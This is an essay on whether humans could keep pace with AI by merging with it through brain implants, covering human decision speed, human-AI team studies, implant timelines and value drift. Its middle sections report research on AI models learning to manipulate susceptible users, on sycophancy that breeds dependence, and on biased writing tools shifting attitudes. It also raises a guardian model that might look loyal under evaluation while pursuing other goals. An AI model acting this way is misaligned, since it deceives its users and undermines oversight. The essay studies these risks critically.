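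"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" calls the feeling of being held back by one's fingers "the Musk illusion". A person who thinks at 10 bits per second could have any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so she feels as if she could have them all at once. The paper predicts that Musk would communicate with a computer wired to his brain at about 10 bits per second, and suggests that he could use a telephone instead. So far the cursor record fits this prediction quite well. The prediction will be wrong if implant users come to make choices at 100 bits per second.

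### Objections to the ten-bit estimate

The estimated rate depends on what the researcher counts. *What Needs to be Known* (2025) cites two estimates for speech, about 39 bits per second counting sounds and about 13 counting words. The figures in the table vary by a factor of ten. But the case for faster cables still fails, because a machine can be a thousand times as fast as even a person who chooses at 50 bits per second.

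Another objection is that the estimate leaves out what people do without thinking. In Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), the neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. He is probably right about walking, but Buterin is concerned with people deciding the future, and processing balance faster would not give a merged person any more say in it.

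Jiang raises the harder problem that all the measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they don't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the brain that no one has yet been able to tap. Speedcubing counts against such a stream, as does the finding that even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time, but Jiang is right to treat the question as open. He doubts that the hidden stream is much faster, partly because the brain evolved to control a body whose muscles work at a certain speed. As mammals evolved, their brains grew several thousandfold in volume, but the rhythms of brain activity hardly changed.

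Angle, the head of Paradromics, accepts that people decide slowly but denies that this makes fast implants pointless. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, he compares an implant to a speed camera. A number plate contains only a few characters, but the camera needs a sharp picture to read them. Similarly, an implant may have to record a great deal of brain activity to find a small decision in it. Paradromics reports in *Think Fast* that its device can carry more than 200 bits per second. This figure is the channel's capacity, not the rate at which anyone has used it to say or choose anything.

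Angle also thinks that counting bits misses what people value about acting. A paralysed golfer could use a few words to tell a robot to play her shot, but most golfers would rather swing the club themselves. He adds that Hamlet spends a soliloquy on a choice between two options, which takes only one bit to express. Angle makes implants for a living, so he has an interest in the conclusion, but his point about agency seems sound, because the importance of a decision has little to do with how much information it takes to express it.

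It also means a slow thinker can control a great deal. Ten bits are enough to pick one option out of 1,024, and the owner of a ship can choose its destination with a single word. Checking takes longer than choosing. An hour of attention at 10 bits per second covers about 7,200 words of English, and a team of AI agents could easily write a hundred times as much. She could choose among summaries instead, but then the AI would decide what went into them.

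### Acting before she has decided

An AI could avoid waiting for its user by acting on her brain activity before she has made a decision. Jiang distinguishes what a device can detect from what a person means to say. An implant might pick up one of several words she is considering, an action she is about to cancel, or irritation with a colleague that she would never express. She has to recognise and approve any of these for it to count as communication.

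Prediction is already useful when the user can see it and correct it. The typing trial used a simple language model to improve the sentences it decoded, much as a phone completes words. Problems arise when the stakes are higher and the system acts faster. Suppose a merged investor's implant detects that she is leaning towards selling a company, and her AI sells it before she has finished thinking. The sale reflects something in her brain, but she might have changed her mind. If the AI waits for her to confirm, it can act only as fast as she decides.

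She could give the AI standing permission to act whenever it is sure enough of her wishes. This seems fine for small matters, and people already let assistants order stationery for them. For large ones, her only decision would be to let the AI make the rest. So a faster read channel can give the AI more information about her without letting her decide more.

### Does her judgement improve the result?

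A slow human could still be useful if she caught mistakes that the machine missed. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, is the best summary of the older evidence. It covers 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each tested people alone, an AI alone and the two together. It reports the differences as Hedges' *g*, the gap between two averages measured in standard deviations.

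People working with an AI did better than people working alone, by 0.64, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23. When people were better than the AI at the task, the combination outperformed both, beating people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by 0.54.

Two of the experiments show why this might happen. When sorting pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 90% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55%, the AI 73%, and the pair only 69%. A person who knows birds can tell when to overrule the AI. Someone who is barely better than chance at spotting fake reviews is also bad at spotting the AI's mistakes, so she sometimes overrules it when it is right.

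Human-AI pairs did better at creating things, such as text, than at choosing between options, where the losses occurred. This is somewhat encouraging for Buterin, who wants artists to work back and forth with their tools, but less so for anyone who hopes that merged humans will make the big decisions.

The AI in those experiments was weak by today's standards, and later work suggests that the human contribution can disappear quickly. For *HealthBench* (2025), Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI asked doctors to write ideal replies to health questions, in some cases starting from an AI's reply. The doctors could improve on replies from OpenAI's September 2024 models, but not on those from its newest models seven months later. OpenAI was assessing its own products, and one of its models graded the replies, though against criteria written by doctors.

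In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky report a fact-checking experiment in which participants gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they were overconfident in their own judgement, and made less effort when the AI seemed sure. The best arrangement let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and passed the doubtful ones to people. Showing people the AI's predictions as well added almost nothing. This counts against merging in particular, because it favours dividing the cases between a person and a machine over having them think about each one together.

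Practice might improve these results, since most participants in such experiments are new to the system they are using. A woman who had lived with the same AI for ten years might know exactly when to distrust it. But Passi argued in 2026 that long use of AI weakens the skills needed to check it, so she could also become worse at overseeing it. An implant doesn't obviously help her learn when to distrust the AI or keep the skills to check it. It would give her the AI's answer sooner, but she would still need a way to tell whether the answer was wrong.

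Chess players have already seen human judgment become less useful in human-computer teams. In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov played a match in León in which each could consult a computer. In 2005, two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won an online tournament open to any combination of people and programs, beating grandmasters who also had computers. They were good at deciding which program to trust in which position, but this skill lost its value as the programs improved. Correspondence chess still allows engines, and nearly all games in its top events are now draws because every player's engine is too strong to lose.

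However, chess has one fixed goal, and so did each of the experiments. Researchers could score the human and the machine against a right answer, or at least a marking scheme. Nobody can score the woman choosing a career that way, because she is partly deciding what she wants. So the evidence counts against the idea that humans will go on improving an AI's answers, but it doesn't show that humans have nothing to contribute in choosing the questions. Real decisions, though, involve both choosing the question and judging the answer. A hospital's managers may know that they want to save lives fairly and still be unable to tell whether the AI's admissions policy does that.

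### Growing more brain

If the human part is too slow, one answer is to make it bigger. Kitamura (2025), in *Assessing Human Intelligence Augmentation Strategies Using Brain Machine Interfaces and Brain Organoids*, models three ways a person could keep up with AI: connecting her brain to a machine, adding brain organoids (neural tissue grown from stem cells), or doing both.

Kitamura judges them by three criteria. Processing capacity is how much thinking the whole system can do. Identity risk is the chance that the addition disrupts the user's sense of being the same person. Consent authenticity is whether the user's decisions are still her own.

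| | Processing capacity | Identity risk | Capacity for authentic consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural brain | Limited | None | Limited |
| Interface | Unlimited | None | Limited |
| Organoid | Unlimited | Uncontrolled | Unlimited |
| Hybrid | Unlimited | Controlled | Unlimited |

Kitamura assumes that any thinking that determines whether consent is valid must take place in the user's own brain. A machine can do the preparatory work, but she still has to process whatever passes between it and her. The flow of information she must process in order to consent, *I*, therefore can't exceed her brain's capacity, Φ. Improving the machine doesn't raise this limit, but adding an organoid does, because Kitamura counts its living tissue as part of her brain. The limit then becomes Φ + Δφ, where Δφ is the organoid's contribution.

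He then assumes that AI's ability grows exponentially and that people accept only as much augmentation as they need. At first they need none. Later an interface is enough, and after that only organoids or a hybrid let them keep up. He prefers the hybrid because it needs less new tissue than organoids alone for the same total capacity, and he assumes that the risk to identity rises with the amount of tissue.

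The model makes the point about slow thinkers precise, but its assumptions produce most of its conclusions. It assigns interfaces no identity risk because its formula measures only the size of the organoid, so it can't represent Schneider's worry about replacing neurons with chips. It is also unclear why lab-grown neurons should count as the user's brain as soon as a surgeon attaches them, when a chip she has used for thirty years never does. Someone who thinks a person is her psychology would judge both by what they do rather than what they are made of.

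The hybrid's advantage may also be temporary. If the person has to consent to more and more as AI improves, Δφ has to keep growing, and the identity risk grows with it. The machine half can't take over the consenting without breaking Kitamura's own rule about it.

Zheng and Meister raise a more basic doubt, though they don't discuss organoids. A single neuron in the cortex can transmit about 10 bits per second, which is as much as a whole person's behaviour conveys. If tens of billions of neurons together produce no more than that, a lack of neurons doesn't seem to be the limit, and adding another billion might not help. They suspect the limit is related to the brain following one line of thought at a time. An organoid that let someone follow two would be an improvement, but nobody knows how to make one, and it might be hard to say whether the result was still one person deciding.

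On 17 November 2026, Neuralink received a US patent for an interface similar to the hybrid, made from neurons grown outside the body. Surgeons would lay the neurons on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would record their activity, and light would stimulate them, according to Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026). The patent doesn't show that the device works, but the design could avoid some of the damage caused by pushing threads into brain tissue. The new cells would serve as a connection rather than as extra brain tissue for thinking, so in Kitamura's terms the device is closer to a better interface than to an organoid.

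### Implants against the AI calendar

Kitamura admits that his model ignores how quickly anyone could develop these technologies, which was Wiblin's worry about merging.

Neuralink took almost three years to get from its first human recipient to permission for a pivotal trial. That trial, LINK, will follow participants for 24 months after surgery, according to AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026). If the first participant has surgery in early 2027, follow-up will last until at least early 2029. The company would then have to apply for permission to sell the device to people with severe paralysis. The speech trial is smaller, with about six participants planned, and will mainly test whether the implant is safe over its first year.

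None of these trials would make a healthy person smarter. That would require new devices with a much better write channel, and then trials in healthy volunteers. Regulators accept the risks of brain surgery for people who can't speak, but they would reasonably ask for much stronger evidence of safety before accepting those risks for healthy people.

On the fastest AI forecasts, all of this will come too late. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for its scenario "AI 2027", says that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Its forecasters put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. If that happens, LINK's participants may still be in follow-up at the time.

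A panel that the Forecasting Research Institute polled in April and May 2026 expects a much longer wait. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the panel's forecasts of when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, assuming this happens this century. The median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events. That would leave time for several generations of implants and some long trials.

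The two groups were forecasting different things, and a milestone that covers every desk job is bound to come later than one about AI research. But this explains only part of the two-decade gap. The panel also answered before AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, and its members might give earlier dates today. The AI Futures Project has had to move its dates too, so neither forecast deserves great confidence. The gap matters for merging because implants good enough to enhance healthy people would probably need something close to the slower timetable.

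### Could AI speed up the implants?

AI might shorten the wait, and it has already done so in software. Jin (2026) reports in *Курсор научился «телепортироваться», скорость выше, чем у здоровых людей* that Neuralink trained a model on 50,000 hours of its participants' brain signals, and that the model cut the time users spend calibrating their implants severalfold. *A Generalist Intracortical Motor Decoder* (2025) describes an academic model that was trained on 2,000 hours of recordings from more than 30 monkeys and humans and improved performance on eight tasks. AI could also help with the problem Sabes described, by learning to predict what stimulation will do.

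The rest of the process is harder to hurry. The 50,000 hours amount to more than 5.7 years of continuous recording, and Łysoń (2026) notes in *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* that the company spent over two years collecting them. More participants would have provided the data sooner, but each needed an operation. Durability takes even longer to establish. In October 2026 Paradromics announced that its electrodes had recorded stable signals in two sheep for more than four years. Neither a computer nor cleverer researchers could have produced that result in less than four years, because follow-up time, like the growth of cells in a dish in the bottleneck formula, can't be shortened by intelligence.

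Implants could arrive much sooner than their record so far suggests if a very capable AI helped develop them. It could design an implant that worked the first time, avoiding years of failures, or simulate a brain so well that regulators accepted shorter trials. Governments that feared being left behind might also allow riskier experiments. But an AI this capable would be better than humans at neuroscience, engineering and medicine before anyone merged with it, and people would be relying on its judgement about what to put in their heads.

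The order could be different if governments held back general AI but allowed narrower systems to work on neuroscience. However, Buterin's emergency pause would last no longer than the follow-up period for one LINK participant.

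## Would augmented people keep their values?

Even if implants arrive in time, and the people who have them can understand and overrule their AI's proposals, they might use that control for ends they would once have hated. A doctor might merge with an AI to cure more patients, and ten years later care only about winning prizes. She would still have her agency, but she would have lost her moral effort, the attempt to care about the good.

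### Drift and growth

People's values change without any implant, often for the better. John Newton captained slave ships in the early 1750s, but in 1788, by then a clergyman, he published a pamphlet against the slave trade. His younger self would probably have disapproved of the change. If value drift includes every change that an earlier self would have disliked, then Newton's change counts as drift, and preventing drift would be a bad idea.

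Reflective endorsement is a better test than the captain's first reaction because it takes into account what he would think once he knew how the change came about. Newton's views changed over decades, as he reflected on what he had seen and done himself.

It also matters whether a person has learned anything. A woman may stop eating meat because she finds out how farms treat pigs. Her beliefs have changed, but she is acting on the same concern for animals. Suppose instead that an implant removed her discomfort about how farms treat pigs without changing what she knows. A change in what someone cares about deserves more suspicion when she has learned nothing, although it can still be growth, as when a man becomes less spiteful with age.

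Some arguments are strong enough to make this distinction unclear. Evolutionary debunking arguments start from the idea that natural selection gave people their moral convictions because those convictions helped their ancestors reproduce, whether or not they were true. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, point out that such arguments favor drastic revisions to human values. They propose using the arguments to test AI. A system that went astray when given one would probably be vulnerable in other ways too.

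An augmented person could face the same test. Suppose augmentation makes a woman clever enough to follow a debunking argument, and she concludes that her love for her children gives her no reason to favour them. No device has directly altered her values, and her reasoning may even be correct. Before the augmentation, she might have wanted to hear the argument and still been horrified by the result. Philosophers have no agreed rule for such cases, so even a full record of how someone changed might not show whether the change was growth or drift.

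### Writing to the brain

The most direct way for a device to change a person's values is to send a signal that changes what they feel or want. Some devices already do this by accident. Doctors use deep brain stimulation (DBS) mainly to treat the tremor and stiffness of Parkinson's disease. A generator in the chest sends current through thin electrodes to small regions deep in the brain that are also involved in mood and motivation.

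Most of these devices run in an open loop, delivering the same pulses whatever the brain is doing. A closed-loop device adjusts its pulses in response to brain activity. According to *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, a closed-loop device for Parkinson's usually monitors a brain rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles a second that tracks how badly the patient is moving, and stimulates more when the rhythm gets stronger. It then measures the brain's response and adjusts again. *Ethical gaps in closed-loop neurotechnology* notes that similar systems already control insulin for people with diabetes.

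Unlike a pancreas, a brain learns. Months of stimulation may change its connections, so that the same pulse has a different effect. If the software also learns, each keeps adjusting to the other, and neither provides a fixed baseline for measuring how much the pair has changed.

Using such a loop to adjust mood is riskier than using it to adjust movement, which is fairly safe. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes an American trial for people with major depression. Doctors spend several days looking for a pattern of brain activity that tracks a patient's symptoms and for a place where stimulation relieves them. They then implant a device that stimulates the brain when the pattern appears, and compare this with stimulation on a fixed schedule.

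This could be a great relief to someone with severe depression. But a pattern that tracks low mood may not show whether the mood is appropriate. Suppose the patient's father dies, and the device detects something close to the old pattern and treats it. She gets through the funeral calmly, and the device has met its target. If this happens with every loss for twenty years, other people might come to matter less to her, because grief is one way people find out how much someone mattered.

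niplav gives another reason to worry about the write channel. Humans evolved among other humans who tried to talk them into things, so they have some defences against speech. They had no reason to evolve defences against signals that arrive directly at their neurons. A device that only reads from the brain doesn't create this danger.

Subtle failures may be worse than dramatic ones. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, an essay in favour of augmentation, recalls a patient whose electrode happened to stimulate an erotic circuit. She pressed the button that activated it so often that she neglected all her obligations. The essay treats debilitating failures like hers as less of a threat to the world, since they leave people unable to achieve much. An implant that slightly reduced its user's sympathy for strangers, by contrast, would leave her as effective as ever.

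### What happened to people with electrodes

Researchers disagree about how often DBS changes personality. Pham and colleagues tested 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation (*Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease*, 2015). The patients scored lower on persistence, and their relatives reported that they acted with less forethought. *Becoming more oneself?* points out that the patients rated their own forethought as unchanged.

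The results of a later study were mostly encouraging. In *A Patient-Centered Perspective on Changes in Personal Characteristics After Deep Brain Stimulation* (2024), Merner, Frazier and colleagues asked patients before surgery which three characteristics they most feared losing, and the answers included kindness, humour and independence. Each patient, and a relative or friend, rated how strongly the patient showed these characteristics before surgery and again six and twelve months later. Among the 49 pairs who finished, the ratings rose on average. Twenty-three patients reported a marked rise in at least one characteristic, and four reported a marked fall. The relatives and friends reported almost the same numbers.

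Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues (2025) asked people to look back and got a gloomier result in *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy*. Of 17 patients with DBS, 12 thought they had become less outgoing, and 14 relatives thought the patient had become more anxious or emotionally unstable. Eight patients believed they had become more agreeable, while seven relatives (four, according to the abstract) believed the opposite. But 11 relatives of the 15 patients who had a drug pump instead of electrodes also reported more emotional instability, so age, medication or the disease itself may explain much of the change.

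Parkinson's itself alters mood, motivation and judgement, as *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams* stresses, so all of this research has trouble separating the effects of DBS from those of the disease. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, note the lack of randomised trials that could do so. Arten and Hamdan (2025), in *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, compared 23 patients who had DBS with 23 who took only drugs, and concluded that DBS had no significant effect on personality. Yet the DBS group was clearly less extraverted, with an average score of 23.0 against 27.6. That group had also had Parkinson's for about twice as long, and nobody had tested its members before surgery.

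The study by Merner and colleagues deserves the most weight because it measured people in advance and assessed them by their own priorities, although it had no comparison group. It suggests that most people can have electrodes deep in their brains for a year and keep what they value about themselves. This is mildly reassuring about implants in general, but it is little evidence about a write channel precise enough for merging. DBS sends crude pulses meant to affect movement, whereas an AI adviser would send detailed signals meant to affect thought.

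### An AI that learns its user

An AI can also change its user without sending anything to her neurons. Developers often train AI systems with a reward, a score that often depends on whether users approve. The system tries different responses and produces more of whatever raises the score. It can raise the score by serving the user better, but also by making her easier to please, even if no company or government intends that.

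Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues demonstrated the mechanism in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while treating the others properly.

Real people also reward responses that may be bad for them. Myra Cheng and colleagues ran two experiments with 1,604 people for *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025). Some participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got a flattering chatbot became surer that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again, so a system that learned from those ratings would flatter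 more.

For *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how far 19 language models could change the opinions of 76,977 people in Britain through conversation. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and more than a third of a conversation's effect remained a month later. Tailoring the arguments to the individual made much less difference. That last result counts somewhat against the fear that an AI with access to someone's brain signals could talk her into anything, but the models had only a few facts about each person, while such an AI could observe how her brain responded to every sentence.

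AI-assisted writing is a closer model of an implant, because the suggestions arrive while a person is forming her thoughts. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 2,582 people to write about public questions, some of them with an autocomplete tool that favoured one side. The attitudes of those who used the tool moved towards its position, and most didn't notice that it was biased or that it had influenced them. Warning them before or after they wrote made no difference.

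None of these experiments measured deep values, and each lasted only minutes, some with a follow-up a few weeks later. Someone may change her mind about the death penalty without caring any less about justice. But the experiments do show that people can adopt a machine's view and mistake it for their own, even when they can see its words on a screen. The woman whose career plan arrives as a hunch would find the machine's influence harder to notice.

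### Reliance that weakens judgement

An AI that never tries to influence its user may still change her by doing things for her. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 software engineers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had an AI assistant scored 50% on a test afterwards, while those who worked without one scored 67%. Experts may also lose skills they already have. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced colonoscopy doctors in Poland. Before their clinics introduced AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI. The study only compared the two periods, so something else, such as a heavier workload, may have contributed to the drop.

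Some skills are hard to separate from the values they serve, so losing the skill can weaken the value. Suppose a man uses an AI to keep track of his friends' troubles, flag when one of them sounds low, and draft messages to them. At first he edits the messages, and later he just approves them. After ten years he may still say sincerely that he cares about his friends, even though he no longer notices how they are. If caring about people includes paying attention to them, he cares less than he did.

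Evidence about dependence of this kind is thinner. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues (2025) assigned 981 people to use a chatbot for four weeks, in different modes and on different topics. People who used it more each day reported more loneliness, more emotional dependence on it and less time with other people. But the participants chose how much to use it, and lonely people may talk to chatbots more. Four weeks is short compared with the life of an implant. The study gives a reason to follow implant users' friendships for years, but it is little help in predicting what will happen to those friendships.

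### New powers and new wants

Values could also change even when augmentation works properly, because new abilities affect what is worth wanting. A woman who can absorb a book in a minute may find dinner with her old friends unbearably slow. She would feel this way because the dinners really had become worse for her, not because she had become cruel or been manipulated.

The philosopher L. A. Paul explains in *Transformative Experience* (2014) why a person couldn't settle beforehand whether this would be a good trade. Some experiences are the only way to learn what something is like, and some also change what a person cares about. Having a child often does both. Paul imagines being offered the chance to become a vampire. Her friends have all done it and love it, and they tell her that no human could understand. She can't work out how much she would enjoy it, because she doesn't know what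 it is like. She can't simply trust her friends either, because the change itself may be what makes people glad to be vampires.

Paul thinks such a choice can still be rational if a person makes it to discover who she will become. That seems a respectable reason to have a child, and perhaps to get an implant. It is a worse reason for a society to put augmented people in charge, because everyone else would have to live with whatever those people turned out to want.

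Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who works on human intelligence amplification, favours it and defended it in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025). In *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), he listed the reasons he could think of why it might instead make an AI catastrophe more likely, though he said he didn't believe all of them. One is that raising IQ may make people more capable without making them wiser. A three-year-old who suddenly gained an adult's strength would be a disaster unless the child also gained an adult's self-control.

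Benson-Tilsen also suggests that society would be worse at instilling values in people far cleverer than anyone it is used to, and worse at noticing when they were mistaken, overconfident or lying. He is thinking mainly of children whose parents choose their genes, but an adult with a powerful implant would have a similar problem if her friends could no longer follow her reasoning well enough to tell her she was wrong.

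### One per cent a week

Slow changes can add up to a large one without ever looking alarming. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an augmented person has a large number of dispositions, such as a habit of forgiving people or a dislike of showing off, and that each week 1% of the original ones still left give way to something new. The share that remains after *n* weeks is:

share remaining = 0.99ⁿ

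After a year this comes to about 59%, and after five years about 7%. Neither she nor her husband would ever see more than a 1% change from one week to the next.

The result assumes that the rate never changes, that every disposition counts equally and is equally likely to be lost, and that none ever comes back. Real people are probably different. Someone's love for her children may be much harder to dislodge than her taste in music, so she might lose 93% of her dispositions and keep the ones that matter most to her. Dispositions also support one another, which could slow the loss at first and then speed it up once a few important ones were gone. The formula also counts a change for the better as a loss.

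The assumption that nothing comes back matters most. Old friends, habits and memories tend to draw people back towards what they used to care about. Suppose that each week a fraction *r* of the lost dispositions returns:

next week's share = 0.99 × this week's share + *r* × (1 − this week's share)

The share then stops falling when it reaches *r* / (*r* + 0.01).

| Lost dispositions that return each week | After one year | After five years | In the long run |
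|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 7% | 0% |
| 0.1% | 60% | 14% | 9% |
| 1% | 67% | 50% | 50% |
| 3% | 78% | 75% | 75% |

After one year, a person with no pull back looks almost the same as one with a weak pull, and not very different from one with a moderate pull. After five years, they differ greatly. Short implant trials would therefore be a poor guide to where users will end up.

Some evidence suggests that such a pull exists. In *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives described changes such as irritability or selfishness after surgery. Some of these changes disappeared within months, while others lasted. But an implant could also weaken whatever draws its user back. If she first loses interest in her friends, they will no longer be around to remind her what she was like.

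### A device with a duty of loyalty

*Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions* (Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany, 2025) proposes that AI systems connected to brains should owe their users the duties that doctors and lawyers owe their clients. The law requires loyalty, care and confidentiality from these professionals, whom it calls fiduciaries, because their clients are vulnerable and can't easily check their work. An implant user is in an even weaker position, since she can't see how the AI interprets her brain signals and it may act on them within milliseconds.

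The proposal builds these duties into the software. One model decodes the user's brain signals and suggests actions. A separate guardian model checks each suggestion against written principles and blocks or redirects any that breach them. Developers would train the guardian on feedback from ethicists, doctors and lawyers and on examples of how human fiduciaries behave, and testers would then try to trick it.

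When a paralysed woman controls a robotic arm, the AI may detect her brain preparing to reach for a cup before she is aware of intending to. The guardian would let the AI use this signal to make the arm more responsive, but not to start the movement before she has consciously decided. The guardian would also check for drift by comparing what the AI decoded with what she then consciously did. If the two no longer matched, the system would recalibrate and give priority to her conscious signals.

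This check would catch an AI that misread its user, but not one that had changed her. If the loop gradually teaches her to want what the AI predicts, its predictions will match her conscious choices more closely, and the check will record an improvement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognize that long use could rewire the brain, and they also want outside reviewers and long-term monitoring of users' autonomy and well-being. These would catch more, but a woman who has happily lost interest in her friends might still score well on both autonomy and well-being.

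A fixed baseline would help. In the 1% example, a monitor that compares each week with the one before would never find a change larger than 1%, but one that compares each week with a record from before surgery would find a loss of more than 5% by the sixth week. However, the second monitor would also flag a conversion like Newton's as a malfunction.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that a guardian AI should warn its user of risks, pause if she seems confused or under pressure, explain the options and then let her go ahead, rather than overrule her for her own good. This is sensible for a decision such as whether to share her brain data with a researcher. It doesn't protect her from drift in her values, because she still has the final say after they have changed. They also acknowledge that a model trained on human feedback may learn to appear loyal during evaluation and then pursue other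 goals. The guardian could therefore have the same fault as the AI it guards against.

### Approving of one's own alteration

An augmented person's own approval of how she has changed may not be reliable, because she judges the change with the mind it altered. An implant that makes her less sociable may also make her less bothered about being unsociable.

Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, discusses a good person who has been brainwashed into doing bad things. She acts on her own beliefs and desires, and in that sense she acts intentionally. Richter concludes that a patient whose personality had changed severely would also act intentionally and, at the level of everyday plans, autonomously, which makes it hard to tell whether her actions are authentically hers. Some patients do feel that something is wrong, and say they feel like a robot.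 But this feeling only helps if part of the earlier person is still there to object. In *Researcher Perspectives on Ethical Considerations in Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation Trials*, scientists who work on closed-loop stimulation raise the same difficulty when they mention patients who don't recognise that their mental state is harming them.

Sometimes doctors can switch a device off and ask the patient whether he wants it on. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch man of 62 with Parkinson's disease. With his stimulator on, he could move, but he was manic and not competent to make decisions. With it off, he was competent but bedridden. His doctors asked him while it was off, and he chose to have it on, knowing that he would have to live in a psychiatric hospital. His endorsement is about as trustworthy as one can be, because the stimulation wasn't affecting his judgment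 when he gave it. But he could give it only because the mania went away when the doctors switched the device off, and changes that a brain has learned over ten years may not go away.

Removing a device doesn't necessarily return a person to normal either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention an Australian woman with epilepsy whose implant warned her of seizures. After the manufacturer collapsed, surgeons took the implant out, and she described the removal as "taking away a part of me".

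A person could also set the standard in advance. The patients in the study by Merner and colleagues did this when they listed what they most feared losing, and people close to them provided a second opinion through their own ratings. Implant users could do the same before surgery and repeat the ratings every year. This seems the most practical of the safeguards, though it protects only what people think to list, and few would list enjoying dinner with their friends.

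The philosopher John Christman suggests looking at how a desire arose and asking whether the person would reject it if she understood the process. This test would help with the autocomplete experiment, since someone who learned that a biased tool had shifted her opinion might well want to reconsider it. The test works less well if the process has also changed her view of which processes are acceptable.

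*Aligning Superintelligent Humans* is more optimistic. It argues that augmentation could improve people's ability to observe their own minds along with their intelligence, which would give them more control over how their values changed. It admits that nobody yet knows how to build an implant that greatly improves thinking while preserving introspection. Better self-knowledge would help a person keep her original values, but if her values had already changed, it would help her just as much to keep the new ones.

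A reader's comment on the essay proposes that a mind that modifies itself should leave an earlier version behind to inspect the result and undo it if necessary. Only an upload could do this, not a brain. The commenter adds that some version of the mind must be able to revise this safeguard, or it will become an empty formality as the mind outgrows it. That is probably true, but it means that an altered version can eventually remove the safeguard.

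### Compared with what?

Defenders of merging can fairly point out that people's values also change without augmentation. In Gallup polls, 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. Few would object if augmented people's values changed as much as this and in as good a direction.

One difference between augmentation and generational change is speed. In the 1% example, a person loses 41% of her original dispositions in a year. The same loss spread over a 25-year generation would be about 0.04% a week, which gives people time to argue about the changes while young and old live side by side. Inherited traits also exert a strong pull on each generation's values. Babies are born with much the same brains as babies a thousand years ago, so each new set of values has to appeal to people with the same need for affection and capacity for sympathy.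 Implants and genetic enhancement could alter those inherited traits. Even with that pull, though, past societies practiced human sacrifice and slavery, so ordinary generational change can also have terrible results.

Merging does better when compared with misaligned autonomous AI, which may never have had human values. An augmented person starts with them, and even if she lost half, she would probably not want everyone dead. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* similarly argues that whatever human brains use as a reward has already produced plenty of kind people.

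Counting how many values survive can be misleading, however. Someone who kept her ambition, courage and loyalty but lost her pity might retain 90% of her values and be more dangerous than before. The method of augmentation matters too. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, Benson-Tilsen expects much more potential for value drift from brain emulation (uploading) than from other methods, because researchers would copy as much of the brain as they could and fill in the details by seeing what worked. The deep brain structures that matter most for values are also more varied than the cortex, and so harder to model accurately. An upload whose values drifted might be little better than a misaligned AI with human memories.

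Drift in values may also be easier to detect and reverse in an AI. Its developers can keep an old copy, give both versions the same tests and go back to the old one if they dislike the result, but nobody can do this with an augmented person.

The comparison also leaves out the AI inside the merger. niplav argues that merging helps only if that AI is already aligned, or at least doesn't pursue its goals relentlessly. An AI that learns to steer its user is misaligned, even if she experiences it as part of herself. Unless developers can prevent this, people who merge to escape misaligned AI will connect it to their brains. Preventing it would solve much of the problem that made autonomous AI dangerous, so people would have less need to merge for safety. Buterin would still object to humans living as the pets of an aligned AI.

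## Who would control the implant

Even an aligned AI might not be aligned with the person whose brain it is connected to. It could faithfully serve the company that runs it, or a government that gives the company orders, while the person mistook its suggestions for her own ideas. Supporters of d/acc fear such central control as much as they fear rogue AI. In 2023 Buterin warned about "weaponized interdependence", which arises when a technology routes everything through a few choke points and their operators use that position to gather information, manipulate people or shut them out. He was writing about the internet, but a mind merged with AI would also have choke points.

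### Six points of control

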